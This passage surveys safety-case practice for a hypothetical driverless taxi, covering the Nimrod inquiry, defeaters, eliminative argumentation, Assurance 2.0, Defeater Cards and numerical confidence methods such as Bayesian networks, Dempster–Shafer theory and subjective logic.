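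In a confidence argument, the developers have to give reasons to believe the assertion, show that they have looked for the remaining gaps in their knowledge, and explain why those gaps are too small to matter. Hawkins and colleagues call the gaps assurance deficits. For Sn1, the company might show that it tested the right version and that a second team checked the labels. One deficit is that few of the test encounters took place in low sun. The company can't plausibly call that gap too small to matter, so it has to run more tests in low sun or keep the taxi off the road in those conditions.

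The developers can also use assurance deficits to decide where to look for problems, by asking how likely the system would be to fail each missing test. A detector trained in daylight would probably do poorly under the railway bridge, so the lack of tests there deserves attention before, say, the lack of tests on streets with unusual paving.

A confidence argument also contains assertions, and someone has to decide when to stop justifying them. Hawkins and colleagues stop breaking down the reasons for an assertion once no reasonable observer would deny that the cited document counts as positive evidence. In practice, the first people to judge this are usually the argument writer's colleagues, who want the project to succeed.

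### The Nimrod safety case and its critics

Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes and to discount evidence against it. It is dangerous in a safety case because the people writing it usually believe the system is safe before they begin.

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's extracts from *The Nimrod Review*, the manufacturer BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team had drawn up a safety case for the Nimrod, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, quoted in the London Review of Books article *Normalisation of deviance*, concluded that the safety case "was riddled with errors" and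 "missed the key dangers". The people involved had assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because the fleet had flown successfully for 30 years.

The Nimrod's thirty years of flying were evidence about its accident rate, but they didn't show that the aircraft had no fire hazard, and they were a poor reason to search less carefully for one. A taxi company with a good road record will also be tempted to search less carefully for hazards. The Nimrod case also shows that appointing an independent adviser is not enough to prevent confirmation bias.

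Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, faults both the method and how people apply it. In a 2014 discussion among safety engineers, Andrew Rae summarised her argument that regulators can adopt the mindset of the people presenting the evidence when they should act as adversaries. The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* describes a "Paperwork Culture", in which employees write elaborate arguments that a system is safe but do little to make it so. It adds that the Nimrod inquiry named the use of safety cases as a major contributor to the accident.

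Leveson also wrote that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson, in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, calls this a "bold statement". The comparison is also weak evidence against safety cases, because it can't separate their effect from the dangers of the industry. Offshore drilling is dangerous under any kind of regulation, and Britain imposed safety cases on it because of the Piper Alpha disaster.

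Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020) defend safety cases in *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?*. They reject some criticisms because they rest on false premises, such as that developers write safety cases only at the end of a project. But they find the worry about confirmation bias credible and admit that the evidence for the value of safety cases is poor. The main study of safety cases' effectiveness relied on published literature and interviews, and the reports of successful projects are little more than detailed anecdotes. Habli and colleagues add that most other safety activities lack such evidence too, so the question should be whether safety cases work better than the alternatives.

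Some practitioners doubt that confirmation bias is a special problem for safety cases. Peter Ladkin (2014), in the mailing-list thread *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, asked why the engineers who assess civil aircraft don't suffer badly from it too. *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, another post on the list, mentions companies that present the same case for the same equipment under both systems. These are personal observations, and at most they suggest that safety cases are no worse than other methods. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, cites research showing that it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to write a safety case free of the bias.

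The two sides have since moved closer together. In *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, Hawkins (2025) accepts that confirmation bias, late preparation and pointless paperwork weaken current practice. Hawkins expects better working methods to help more than new notations or tools, and proposes that developers actively look for ways the system may be unsafe.

### Listing doubts and resolving them

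A defeater is a stated reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or a step of reasoning. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) points out that all safety engineers question their own arguments, but often without writing the doubts down. Diemert, Goodenough and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Assurance Through Eliminative Argumentation*, distinguish defeaters by what they attack, and the taxi provides an example of each:

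- A rebutting defeater attacks a claim. The detector finds pedestrians, *unless they carry large umbrellas in low sun*.
- An undermining defeater attacks evidence. The detector passed its tests, *but the taxis run a different version*.
- An undercutting defeater attacks an inference. G2 and G3 establish G1, *unless somebody steps out late*.

The developers investigate each doubt. They can check the version by comparing the software files, and if the files match, they dismiss the doubt. They can test the detector with umbrellas and retrain it if it does badly. The doubt about pedestrians who step out late is justified, so they have to change the taxi as well as the argument. For instance, they could add a goal that the taxi approaches every crossing slowly enough to stop for someone who steps out 10 metres ahead, which means about 29 km/h or less.

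Someone could still step out three metres ahead. If the company judges this rare enough and thinks slowing down further would do little good, it can accept the remaining risk as a residual doubt and give its reasons. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which applies the same approach to advanced AI models, treats a safety case as incomplete until its developers have dismissed or accepted every defeater. It also recommends investigating the most significant defeaters first and keeping a way to add new ones after deployment.

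Eliminative argumentation builds the whole case out of doubts. John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein developed it from Francis Bacon's idea, published in 1620, that one can establish a theory by refuting every reason it might be false. Diemert and colleagues illustrate it with the claim that it will snow in Vancouver tomorrow. One doubt is that the air may be too dry. A storm over the Pacific counters this doubt, but the wind might change. Evidence about the wind addresses that possibility, and the diagram marks any remaining doubt about the evidence as residual. Another doubt is that the air may be too warm. The rule that moisture and cold together are enough for snow can also have defeaters.

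This method makes the remaining doubts visible, but its conclusion follows only if the list of doubts is complete. Suppose the developers list late detection, worn brakes and a slippery road as reasons why the taxi might stop too late, and then rule out all three. The taxi could still stop too late for a fourth reason. Concluding that it will stop in time because those three are ruled out is the fallacy of "denying the antecedent", which Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024) warn against in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*. Diemert and colleagues acknowledge that listing doubts replaces the original question with the question of whether anyone has found all the doubts. A developer can answer that experienced people searched systematically, but some doubt will remain, which is again ontological uncertainty, this time about the argument instead of the road.

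GSN users can record doubts without adopting eliminative argumentation, by using the "dialectic" extension in the 2021 edition of the standard. A special arrow marks a challenge to a goal, an item of evidence or the link between them, and a large X marks whatever the challenge refutes. Bloomfield and colleagues point out that the standard relies on expert judgement to decide how a successful challenge affects the rest of the argument, and lets practitioners choose which challenges to keep in the final version.

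### Assurance 2.0

Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0 has stricter rules. A claim can be true, false or unsupported, and the status of a defeater determines what happens to the claim it challenges. The table below gives the rules for ordinary defeaters.

| Defeater | Claim it challenges | What the developers do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Not yet investigated | Unsupported | Investigate the doubt |
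| Shown to be true | Unsupported | Change the argument or the system, or accept a small residual doubt |
| Shown to be false | Same as before the challenge | Keep the defeater as a comment, if it is useful |

A true defeater makes a claim unsupported rather than false, because it may only remove the reason to believe the claim. For example, if the company tested the wrong version of the detector, the one in the taxis may still be excellent. Any claim that depends on an unsupported claim is unsupported too, so a single open question about Sn1 leaves G2 unsupported, and therefore G1, however good the braking trials were.

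Bloomfield and Rushby assess a finished case from several perspectives. The main positive perspective is logical and requires each step to follow from the claims below it without a gap. Developers may need to add a "side-claim" stating what the step assumes. For the step from G2 and G3 to G1, the side-claim would be that seeing pedestrians from 50 metres away and then stopping is all that G1 requires. Writing this down makes it easy to think of the late pedestrian. The other positive perspective, which is optional, is a numerical estimate of confidence.

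The negative perspective is the search for defeaters. Bloomfield and colleagues use the example of an electrician who argues that a new light is OK because the bulb, switch and wiring are OK. A critic objects that any of them could fail soon. The electrician has evidence that the bulb is a long-life one, which answers part of the objection, but none about how long the switch and wiring will last, so the electrician has to extend the argument to cover future failures.

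From the residual perspective, the developers check that the doubts they have accepted are small enough, both individually and together. Bloomfield and Rushby call a doubt significant if its risk is above the threshold for concern, and the developers must then reduce or eliminate it. Minor doubts are below the threshold but can add up. In their example, human reviewers check the cases that an automatic code checker cannot decide. Reviewers make mistakes, so 10 such cases might be acceptable but 100 would not. Similarly, one crossing where a hedge hides waiting pedestrians might be tolerable in the taxi's area, but 100 would not be. Negligible doubts are trivial even in large numbers.

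The finished argument should be "indefeasible", meaning that the developers are confident that no remaining doubt would change the decision. This is a demanding standard for a driverless taxi. Bloomfield and Rushby say that justified confidence requires near-complete understanding of how a system works, and nobody understands a large neural network that well. They say their paper mainly concerns conventional systems such as aircraft flight controls. The taxi's developers could come closer to the standard by making the taxi depend less on the detector, for instance by keeping its speed low and giving it a separate braking system.

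### Whether a resolved doubt adds confidence

Diemert and colleagues hold that confidence in a claim rises each time someone resolves a doubt about it. Their example is the worry that a sorting routine may have a defect. If code inspection and tests find none, confidence that the routine is free of defects is moderate, and a mathematical proof raises it to high. Bloomfield and colleagues disagree. They think refuting a doubt, or "defeater", only cancels it and "leaves the original case unscathed".

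They warn in particular against empty exchanges, in which a critic says that a claim is false and the developers reply only that it is not. A useful reply has to add something new, such as by identifying a fault in the critic's reasoning.

Whether disproving a doubt should raise a reader's confidence depends on whether the reader already had that doubt. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 90% chance that the detector's good test score reflects a good detector, a 5% chance that the company tested the wrong version, and a 5% chance that something else is wrong. If the company proves that it tested the right version, the regulator's confidence should rise to 0.90 ÷ 0.95, or about 95%. A regulator who had never thought about versions has no reason to become more confident when the company raises the doubt and disproves it. They might even become less confident if they start to wonder what else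 they have missed.

In the sorting example, the proof raises confidence because it is new evidence about the routine. Assurance 2.0 can credit such evidence in the main argument. It seems better for a safety case to do the same and give no credit for the number of doubts resolved. A score based on that number, such as the "Baconian probability" that some supporters of eliminative argumentation use, would reward a company for listing doubts it could easily answer.

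### Defeater Cards

Even a good list of doubts, or "defeaters", is hard to check if each entry is one vague sentence. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, found that several published defeaters amounted to "Unless it doesn't work". Their remedy, published in June 2026, is a standard form with fields for what the doubt challenges, why it matters, who raised it, when and where it applies, and how the developers have responded. Other fields cover the version, the assumptions behind the doubt, the limits of the response, and whether the doubt is open, mitigated or residual.

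The researchers based the form on their own experience and 46 papers about safety cases and related documentation. Two of them coded the papers independently and then resolved their disagreements. They arrived at 16 criteria for a well-documented defeater.

One example card concerns a drone that flies beyond its operator's sight and has to detect other aircraft. In conditions such as glare or radar clutter, its sensors disagree and it keeps switching between "avoid" and "ignore". According to the card, this happened in 15% of 100 test missions. The card also states an assumption that had been easy to miss, that sensor noise is the same in every environment. The proposed remedy is to keep the camera from pointing too close to the sun, which is not possible on every model.

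The card gives enough detail for a reviewer to question it, whereas a one-sentence defeater would have left nothing to check. For example, keeping the camera away from the sun does not address radar clutter. The card also says that evasive manoeuvres delayed by "more than 1.5 seconds" broke a two-second limit, but a delay of 1.6 seconds would not break it.

Gohar and colleagues tried the form on the drone and on a circuit made of DNA, and published twelve more cards for seven systems. This shows people who know the form well can fill it in for very different technologies. They have not yet run a study with other users, so it is unknown whether the cards help reviewers find more mistakes or are worth the time they take.

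The cards also do not prevent a company from choosing its doubts selectively, which Gohar and colleagues call "defeater hacking". Suppose the taxi company lists and resolves 40 doubts about problems such as flat tyres and dirty lenses, but leaves out the pedestrian who steps out late. Its record of 40 out of 40 looks better than a more careful company's 42 out of 45. Gohar and colleagues suggest formal criteria for completeness, doubts generated automatically from failure records, and outside assessment. Outside assessment seems the most important, because a company can game criteria that it applies to itself.

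Engineers also disagree about whether the finished case should show the doubts. Bloomfield et al. quote a colleague, Shankar, who says that "an assurance argument is a brief, not a debate". Their software can hide or show resolved defeaters. Gohar et al. want to preserve even rejected objections, because an auditor can learn as much from them as from accepted ones. After Nimrod, showing the doubts seems preferable, since an assessor who sees only the finished argument can't tell how hard anyone tried to refute it.

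### Language models as authors and critics

Language models can produce doubts far faster than people in a review meeting can. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) is about using them in eliminative argumentation. *CoDefeater* (2024) examines in two case studies whether they can identify defeaters and suggest new ones to human analysts. Models have improved so much since 2024 that scores from that time would be a poor guide to how current ones perform. Researchers have also begun to explore using language models to review whole safety arguments. Bloomfield and Rushby have taken part in experiments in which models such as ChatGPT translate the claims of a safety case into a more formal notation, so that other software can analyse the claims' meaning.

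A critic of safety arguments can miss a real doubt or raise a baseless one. Suppose experts have listed 20 doubts about the taxi, and a model produces 50, of which 15 match the experts' list. The model has missed a quarter of the known doubts. The other 35 are not necessarily baseless, because one of them may concern the late pedestrian whom the experts forgot. Someone has to judge each of them, which adds to the time it takes to use the model. The comparison also does not reveal doubts that both the experts and the model missed.

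Gohar and colleagues recommend recording which tools helped find each defeater, since training can bias a language model. This matters most when a company uses the same model to write the argument and to challenge it. If the model omits late pedestrians from the argument, it may well omit them again when it generates challenges. A different model, or a person who has watched people use the crossing, would be a more independent check.

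## Numerical measures of confidence in a safety argument

A regulator who has read the taxi's safety case, with its list of resolved and residual doubts, still has to decide whether the argument is strong enough. Since the 1990s, researchers have proposed ways to calculate confidence in such an argument. An analyst assigns numbers to the evidence, states how each step of the argument combines them, and calculates a figure for the top claim.

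Numbers can prevent misunderstandings, but they can also understate uncertainty. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, recall that people deciding on the Bay of Pigs invasion interpreted the phrase "fair chance" differently, which contributed to the invasion's failure. They also recall that before the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, engineers had serious worries about its rubber seals in cold weather, but managers relied on numerical risk estimates that made too little allowance for unknowns.

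### Adding up the doubts

Confidence in a claim here means the assessor's own probability that it is true, and doubt is one minus confidence. Suppose a top claim needs all of its supporting claims, and that together they are enough to establish it. It can then fail only if at least one of them is false, and the probability of that is never more than the sum of the separate doubts:

doubt in the top claim ≤ doubt in claim 1 + doubt in claim 2 + … + doubt in claim *n*

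If a safety argument depends on ten claims, each held with 99% confidence, confidence that all ten are true could be as low as 90%. If the claims are independent, it is 0.99¹⁰, or 90.4%, which is only slightly higher. With a hundred such claims, the lower bound falls to zero, and the figure under independence is 37%.

Bloomfield and Rushby used this calculation in earlier versions of Assurance 2.0, but now recommend it only in special cases because the figure for a large argument is always very low. That doesn't make the figure wrong. If every claim is necessary and nobody knows how the claims are related, confidence in the individual claims doesn't guarantee a higher figure for the whole argument. To get a higher figure, developers have to add information about how the claims are related, and the more elaborate methods are mostly ways to add it.

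### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network like the one that linked rain to missed pedestrians can also represent an argument. *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases* (Diemert and Weber, 2026) describes a version by Chris Hobbs and Martin Lloyd. The analyst gives each item of evidence a probability and specifies, for each step, whether the parent claim needs all of its supporting claims or only one. The analyst also sets a weight for each supporting claim and a "leakage" value for whatever those claims leave out. These settings produce a table of probabilities.

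Suppose the table for the taxi gives G1 a probability of 98% if G2 and G3 are both true, 10% if only G3 is true, 5% if only G2 is true, and zero if neither is. The 2% missing from the first figure allows for things like the pedestrian who steps out late. With 95% confidence in G2 and 98% in G3, and assuming that the two are independent:

P(G1) = 0.95 × 0.98 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.98 × 0.10 + 0.95 × 0.02 × 0.05 ≈ 0.918

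The main advantage of a Bayesian network is that it does not have to assume independence. Bloomfield and Rushby model a case in which developers use the same specification to write both the software and the test oracle, which decides whether each test result is correct. If the specification is wrong, both are likely to be wrong, and the software may pass its tests anyway. Bloomfield and Rushby report that an incorrect program would have a 33% chance of passing, and that checking the quality of the specification first would reduce this to 13%.

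The published probabilities give about 14% and 8% instead, so there seems to be an error. It does little harm, since the inputs are illustrative and the check helps in either case. But the network has only five variables. A safety case may have hundreds of claims, and an assessor is unlikely to notice a similar error by reading the result.

### Dempster–Shafer theory

In ordinary probability, 95% confidence in a claim means 5% confidence that it is false. An engineer who has seen very few tests may not want to commit to either figure. Dempster–Shafer theory lets the engineer leave part of the belief uncommitted, and includes a rule for combining evidence from independent sources.

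Suppose that braking trials give G3 a belief of 0.8 and a disbelief of 0.1, with 0.1 uncommitted, and that a simulation gives it 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. Dempster's rule multiplies every judgement from one source by every judgement from the other. It discards the contradictory pairs, which here amount to 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.15, and scales up the rest to fill the gap:

combined belief = (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.7) ÷ (1 − 0.15) ≈ 0.93

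Discarding the contradictions can lead to strange results. Suppose the taxi stops for no apparent reason. One expert is 99% sure that the camera caused it and gives the brakes 1%. Another is 99% sure that the software caused it and also gives the brakes 1%. The brakes are the only cause that both experts consider possible, so the rule gives the brakes 100%, although both experts thought this cause very unlikely.

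Critics have long objected to results like this. According to *Can you trust your ML metrics?* (Herd and Burton, 2024), the computer scientist Audun Jøsang replies that people have applied the rule to situations it does not fit. Jøsang's own system, subjective logic, therefore has many rules for different situations.

### Subjective logic and a test score of 99.5%

The estimates of how well the detector found people in fog were subjective opinions. In general, suppose that *r* results favour a claim and *s* count against it. Adding a constant *W* to these counts gives a total *N*, and the belief *b*, the disbelief *d* and the uncertainty *u* are shares of that total:

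*b* = *r* ÷ *N*, *d* = *s* ÷ *N* and *u* = *W* ÷ *N*

The fog estimates used the usual value of 2 for the constant *W*. A larger *W* makes uncertainty shrink more slowly as results come in. The expected value is *b* + *au*, where the base rate *a*, usually 0.5, is the probability one would assign without any evidence. An opinion also gives a probability distribution, from which one can calculate an interval for the true rate.

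Burton, Herd and Zacchi (2024) use such opinions to evaluate safety requirements for learned components. Suppose the taxi's detector must have a recall (the share of real pedestrians it finds) of at least 98%. In a test it finds 39,800 pedestrians and misses 200, so the measured recall is 99.5%. With 40,000 results, the uncertainty is only 0.00005.

The formulas assume that the test is sound. Herd and Burton account for doubts about this with "trust discounting". If *t* is the belief that the test deserves trust, they multiply *b* and *d* by *t* and add the remainder to *u*. Suppose the company has 99.5% belief that the labels are right and 99% belief that the test images represent the city, with the rest uncommitted in both cases.

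| Opinion about recall | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Expected recall | Lower end of 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Test results alone | 0.9950 | 0.0050 | 0.00005 | 99.50% | 99.4% |
| With doubt about the labels | 0.9900 | 0.0050 | 0.0050 | 99.25% | 98.2% |
| With doubt about representativeness too | 0.9801 | 0.0049 | 0.0150 | 98.76% | 96.3% |

The expected recall is still above the target, but the lower end of the interval is now well below it. The formulas would give an uncertainty of 0.015 for about 131 test results, so two small doubts have made 40,000 results no more informative than 131. Another 40,000 images from the same source would barely reduce the uncertainty.

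Fraunhofer IKS, the German institute where Herd and Burton did this work, describes a traffic-sign classifier with a measured recall of 98%. The conservative estimate was about 96% after they allowed for the size of the test, and about 95% after they also accounted for the model's calibration.

Herd, Zacchi and Burton (2024), in *A deductive approach to safety assurance*, used an opinion of this kind to calculate confidence in a top claim. Their classifier had to recognise construction-site signs so that a car on a motorway could hand control back to its driver. It found 500 signs and missed 10. They judged it "very likely" that the camera was working and the weather was within the specified limits, and converted this judgement into an expected value of 91%. They had no evidence about what would happen if either condition failed. For the top claim, they calculated an expected value of 98%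 and a lower bound of 89.6%.

The 98% is surprisingly high. With even odds for the unknown case, ordinary probability gives 0.911 × 0.979 + 0.089 × 0.5, or about 94%. To reach 98%, the system would have to do about as well with a faulty camera or in bad weather as in normal conditions. The deduction formula gives the higher figure because it recalculates the base rate from the known case. If the base rate is 0.5 instead, the lower bound drops to about 80%. A reader of the safety case would see only the result and have no reason to suspect that it depended on an optimistic default.

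### Covering the whole argument

Earlier uses of subjective logic dealt with particular kinds of argument step. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (Herd, Kelly and colleagues, May 2026) covers goals, evidence and assumptions together. It assigns each element an opinion and each link an operation that determines how opinions pass along it. If a goal needs all its subgoals, the analyst multiplies their opinions; if one subgoal would be enough, the analyst uses a different formula. If several independent items of evidence concern the same claim, the analyst fuses the opinions on them, which reduces the uncertainty.

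The links also need justification. For each one, the analyst states how strongly to believe the conclusion if the premise is true and if it is false. In one example, the researchers gave each link a belief of 0.95 in the first case and full disbelief in the second. Even with perfect evidence, belief in the top claim reached only 0.86, and the remaining 0.14 was uncertainty that came entirely from the links. This result is useful because developers who focus on gathering more test data can easily forget the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim.

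The combined belief depends heavily on how the analyst classifies each step. One goal in the example has no evidence, but the researchers fuse it with a well-supported goal as a second, redundant line of argument, so the combined belief stays at 0.95. If the parent claim needed both goals, multiplying the opinions would reduce the belief to about 0.32. A company with a missing test report would therefore have a strong incentive to call the missing evidence redundant.

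Fusion also assumes that the sources of evidence are independent. If the company reports two measures calculated from the same test images as separate evidence, the method counts the images twice and halves the uncertainty. Herd and colleagues acknowledge that safety arguments often violate this assumption, and that larger arguments require more judgements about links. They leave both problems to future work.

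### Counts of doubts and verbal levels

Some methods avoid probabilities. In eliminative argumentation, developers who have listed five reasons to doubt a claim and resolved three express their confidence as a "Baconian probability" of "3 out of 5". Herd and Burton stress that this does not mean 60%, and that developers cannot combine it with measured rates. One of the two remaining doubts might be trivial and the other fatal. If the developers find a sixth doubt, the count falls to 3 out of 6, although they now understand their system better. They can use the count to track progress through a fixed list, but not to estimate how likely the claim is to be true.

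Certus, a method by Diemert and Weber, expresses belief in words, using nine levels from "reject" through "uncertain" to "certain". Each level corresponds to a range with gradual edges on a scale of belief. The analyst assigns a level to each item of evidence and writes a rule for each step of the argument. For instance, a rule might set belief in G1 to the lower of the beliefs in G2 and G3, so low belief in G2 would make belief in G1 low even if belief in G3 were high.

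Taking the lowest level prevents strong claims from hiding a weak one, but it does not account for how small doubts add up. If belief in each necessary claim is very high, the rule makes belief in the whole very high, whether there are ten claims or a thousand. Analysts can write more cautious rules in Certus, but they have to recognise the need for them.

### How NASA tested the methods

Most proposals for calculating confidence include an example in which the result looks reasonable. In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016), Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA asked whether such examples were enough reason to rely on the techniques. They examined twelve techniques, of which five used Bayesian networks, six used Dempster–Shafer theory or its relatives, and one used weighted averages. They tried to reproduce each technique's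 own example and then altered it to see whether the result stayed plausible. They kept the original weights and formulas where they could, so that defenders of a technique could not blame a strange result on Graydon and Holloway's choices.

They found implausible results for nine of the twelve. For two of the other three, they had no example they could reproduce, and the third's example was unsuitable for this kind of test.

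One of the nine was a Dempster–Shafer technique by Anaheed Ayoub and colleagues. The altered example is an argument that a system is safe because its developers have dealt with all 21 identified hazards. Mathematical verification shows that they have eliminated hazards 1 to 20, and a fault analysis and a set of tests show that hazard 21 is sufficiently rare. The analyst rates how sufficient and how insufficient each item of evidence is, and counts the remainder as uncertainty. Each verification result starts with 0.8 for sufficient, 0.1 for insufficient and 0.1 for uncertain.

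Graydon and Holloway then supposed that the verification of hazard 20 went badly and changed its ratings to 0.05, 0.90 and 0.05. Finally, they kept the bad result but described hazards 1 to 19 as a single hazard.

| Version of the argument | Sufficient | Insufficient | Uncertain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good evidence for all 21 hazards | 0.801 | 0.101 | 0.099 |
| Bad result for hazard 20 | 0.765 | 0.139 | 0.096 |
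| Bad result for hazard 20, with hazards 1 to 19 merged | 0.079 | 0.053 | 0.868 |

The technique accepts the argument in the second row because sufficiency is still far above uncertainty. But hazard 20 could kill someone no matter how well the developers have controlled the others. The technique rejects the argument in the third row, although the system and the evidence are the same as in the second. A company could therefore turn a rejection into an acceptance by dividing its hazards more finely.

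Another example used a Bayesian technique by Xingyu Zhao and colleagues, in which 85% confidence that a list of hazards was complete led to 89.5% confidence that the system was safe. When Graydon and Holloway reduced the 85% to 0.1%, confidence in safety fell only to 86.4%, so the technique still produced high confidence in safety when the list was almost certainly incomplete.

A third technique calculated confidence in a hazard log from a questionnaire, which asked whether a second person had checked the log and whether information about the staff's competence was available. Two engineers with a long record of incompetence could get top marks, because that record would count as available information.

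A little evidence supported the techniques. In one experiment, 31 master's students assessed argument steps on a five-point scale, and their answers typically differed from the calculated ones by about one point or less. When the same students repeated an assessment, their answers varied by about as much. But the experimenters had used the students' answers both to set up the method and to test it. After watching a presentation about another technique, 13 of 21 safety experts agreed in a survey that it would make assessments more accurate.

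Graydon and Holloway concluded that these techniques need further validation before anyone uses them to decide whether to put a critical system into service. They proposed three tests. Different people should get similar results from the same argument. Different acceptable arguments for the same system should also give similar results. Over time, systems with higher calculated confidence should have fewer accidents.

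### A reply using elementary probability

In December 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby published a method that they say is not susceptible to these counterexamples. Under this method, assessors first check that the argument is logically sound and that its developers have dealt with every defeater, and only then calculate confidence. A bad verification result for hazard 20 would leave the top claim unsupported, so the assessors would send the argument back before calculating confidence.

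The calculation uses simple formulas that depend on how the supporting claims combine. The following table applies them to three claims with confidences of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80.

| How the claims support the top claim | Calculation | Confidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All are necessary, and nobody knows how they are related | 1 − (0.10 + 0.15 + 0.20) | At least 0.55 |
| All are necessary and independent | 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80 | 0.612 |
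| Each depends on the ones before it | 0.90 × 0.89 × 0.95 | 0.761 |
| Each covers a separate part of the risk | 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.80 | 0.865 |
| Each supports the whole claim independently | 1 − 0.10 × 0.15 × 0.20 | 0.997 |

In the third row, 0.89 and 0.95 are the assessor's confidence in the later claims, assuming the earlier ones are true. In the fourth row, the weights are shares of the total risk. The assessor then multiplies the result by the confidence in the step's side-claim. This method handles the incomplete list of hazards well. If the assessor is 90% confident that the developers have eliminated the listed hazards and 85% confident that the list is complete, confidence in safety is 76.5%. It falls almost to zero if the list is almost certainly incomplete.

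The same three confidences can produce results from 0.55 to 0.997 depending on the formula, so the choice of formula can matter more than the confidences themselves. Bloomfield and Rushby intend the structure of the argument to determine which formula to use. This is easy when each claim depends on the one before, but harder when, for example, two test campaigns overlap to an unknown extent. In such cases, they suggest trying several formulas to see how much the result changes.

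The weighted average can be higher than the probability that every hazard is under control, and a regulator who confused the two would be too optimistic. In one of their examples, 60% of the risk comes from one hazard alone, 30% from another alone and 10% from everything else, and the confidence that each is under control is 90%, 95% and 80% respectively. The weighted average is 90.5%, but the probability that all three claims are true cannot be higher than 80%, the lowest of the three confidences. The average is closer to the share of the risk that the developers have dealt with, which is still useful to know.

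An average can still hide a weak claim. If confidence is 99% for 19 of 20 equally weighted hazards and 60% for the other, the average is about 97%. The logical check would catch the weak claim only if the assessors decided that 60% was too low to treat the claim as true, and Bloomfield and Rushby set no threshold for this decision.

They call the objection about dividing hazards "contrived", because an argument should divide naturally and smaller pieces of evidence would each earn less confidence. A better answer is to weight each hazard by its share of the risk, which their formula allows. If an analyst splits a hazard that carries half the risk into ten equal parts, each part should have a weight of one twentieth, and the average does not change. The problem comes from giving every hazard the same weight, as all the examples that Graydon and Holloway studied did. But weighting by risk requires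 someone to estimate each hazard's share, which is largely guesswork for a new kind of vehicle.

Another of their examples gives an implausible result. Testing gives 95% confidence that a program contains no unreachable code (code that can never run), and an automatic analysis gives 90%. If the two methods are independent, the combined confidence is 99.5%. The assessors are only 90% confident that the methods are independent enough, so they multiply 99.5% by 90% and get 89.5%, which is lower than the confidence from testing alone. The combined figure should be at least 95%, because the assessors would still have the testing result even if the two methods overlapped completely.

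Bloomfield and Rushby also suggest a use for the final figure, which partly answers a complaint by Graydon and Holloway that few proposals explained how to base a decision on it:

*R* = *P* × *R*₁ + (1 − *P*) × *R*₂

Here *P* is the confidence in the argument, *R*₁ is the risk if the argument is right and *R*₂ is the risk if it is wrong. Suppose the taxi would have one collision per 38.5 million km if its safety case is right and one per million km if it is wrong. With 90% confidence, the expected rate is one per 8.1 million km, and four-fifths of that comes from the 10% chance that the argument is wrong. With 70% confidence, it is one per 3.1 million km, which is worse than the rate for human drivers in Germany, one per 3.85 million. The calculation shows how much doubt about the argument could add to the expected risk, but *R*₂ is the risk of a taxi that its developers have misunderstood,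 and nobody can estimate that well.

Bloomfield and Rushby have not tested whether assessors who use the method make better decisions, or whether two teams would arrive at similar figures. They present it as a supplement to logical review, which can help assessors compare arguments and decide where more evidence is worth gathering. The method is better suited to these uses than to deciding whether the taxi may operate, because a comparison can be useful even if all the figures are somewhat wrong.

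### What practitioners use

Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024), in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, interviewed 19 people who had worked on real assurance cases, nine of them in the automotive industry. The interviewees averaged 16 years' experience in assurance. Only two had used a quantitative method on a real system. All 19 had used reviews by colleagues or independent experts, 12 had used defeaters and nine checklists.

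Thirteen people had a negative opinion of quantitative methods and one had a positive opinion. Some argued that "a number with no basis in reality is worse than no number", because people who trust numbers in other branches of engineering may trust this one too. Others doubted that experts could turn their knowledge of a process into reliable inputs, or expected trouble defending a figure such as 86% to a regulator. Ten said the results were hard to interpret. If the calculated confidence is 0.82, it is unclear whether the system is ready, or whether it would be ready at 0.87.

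The one supporter had used a Bayesian method and found that experts gave useful judgements when they could react to a starting figure, even an arbitrary one. A starting figure may well make the task easier, but people's estimates tend to stay close to the first number they see.

The sample was small and came from the researchers' own professional contacts, so the proportions may not hold for the whole field. At least 11 of the 13 critics had never used a quantitative method on a real system. Their views explain why few companies adopt these methods, but are weaker evidence about how well the methods work. Eight participants still thought that assessing confidence in general should be mandatory, and another eight would recommend it.

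Thirteen of the 19 named extra work as a barrier. Diemert and Weber have since estimated how much work three of the methods would take for an argument with about 350 nodes, roughly the average size of six published cases. They multiplied the number of decisions an analyst has to make by the time each one takes.

| Method | Decisions | Estimated hours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Certus | 390 | 13 |
| Bayesian network (Hobbs and Lloyd) | 480 | 14 |
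| Dempster–Shafer (Idmessaoud and colleagues) | 735 | 26 |

Diemert and Weber assume that each judgement about evidence takes five minutes and each decision about a reasoning step takes 30 seconds, figures they say they chose by intuition. They also assume that software supplies sensible defaults for four steps out of five. Without defaults, an analyst who wrote out every possible rule in Certus would have to make more than 10,000 decisions.

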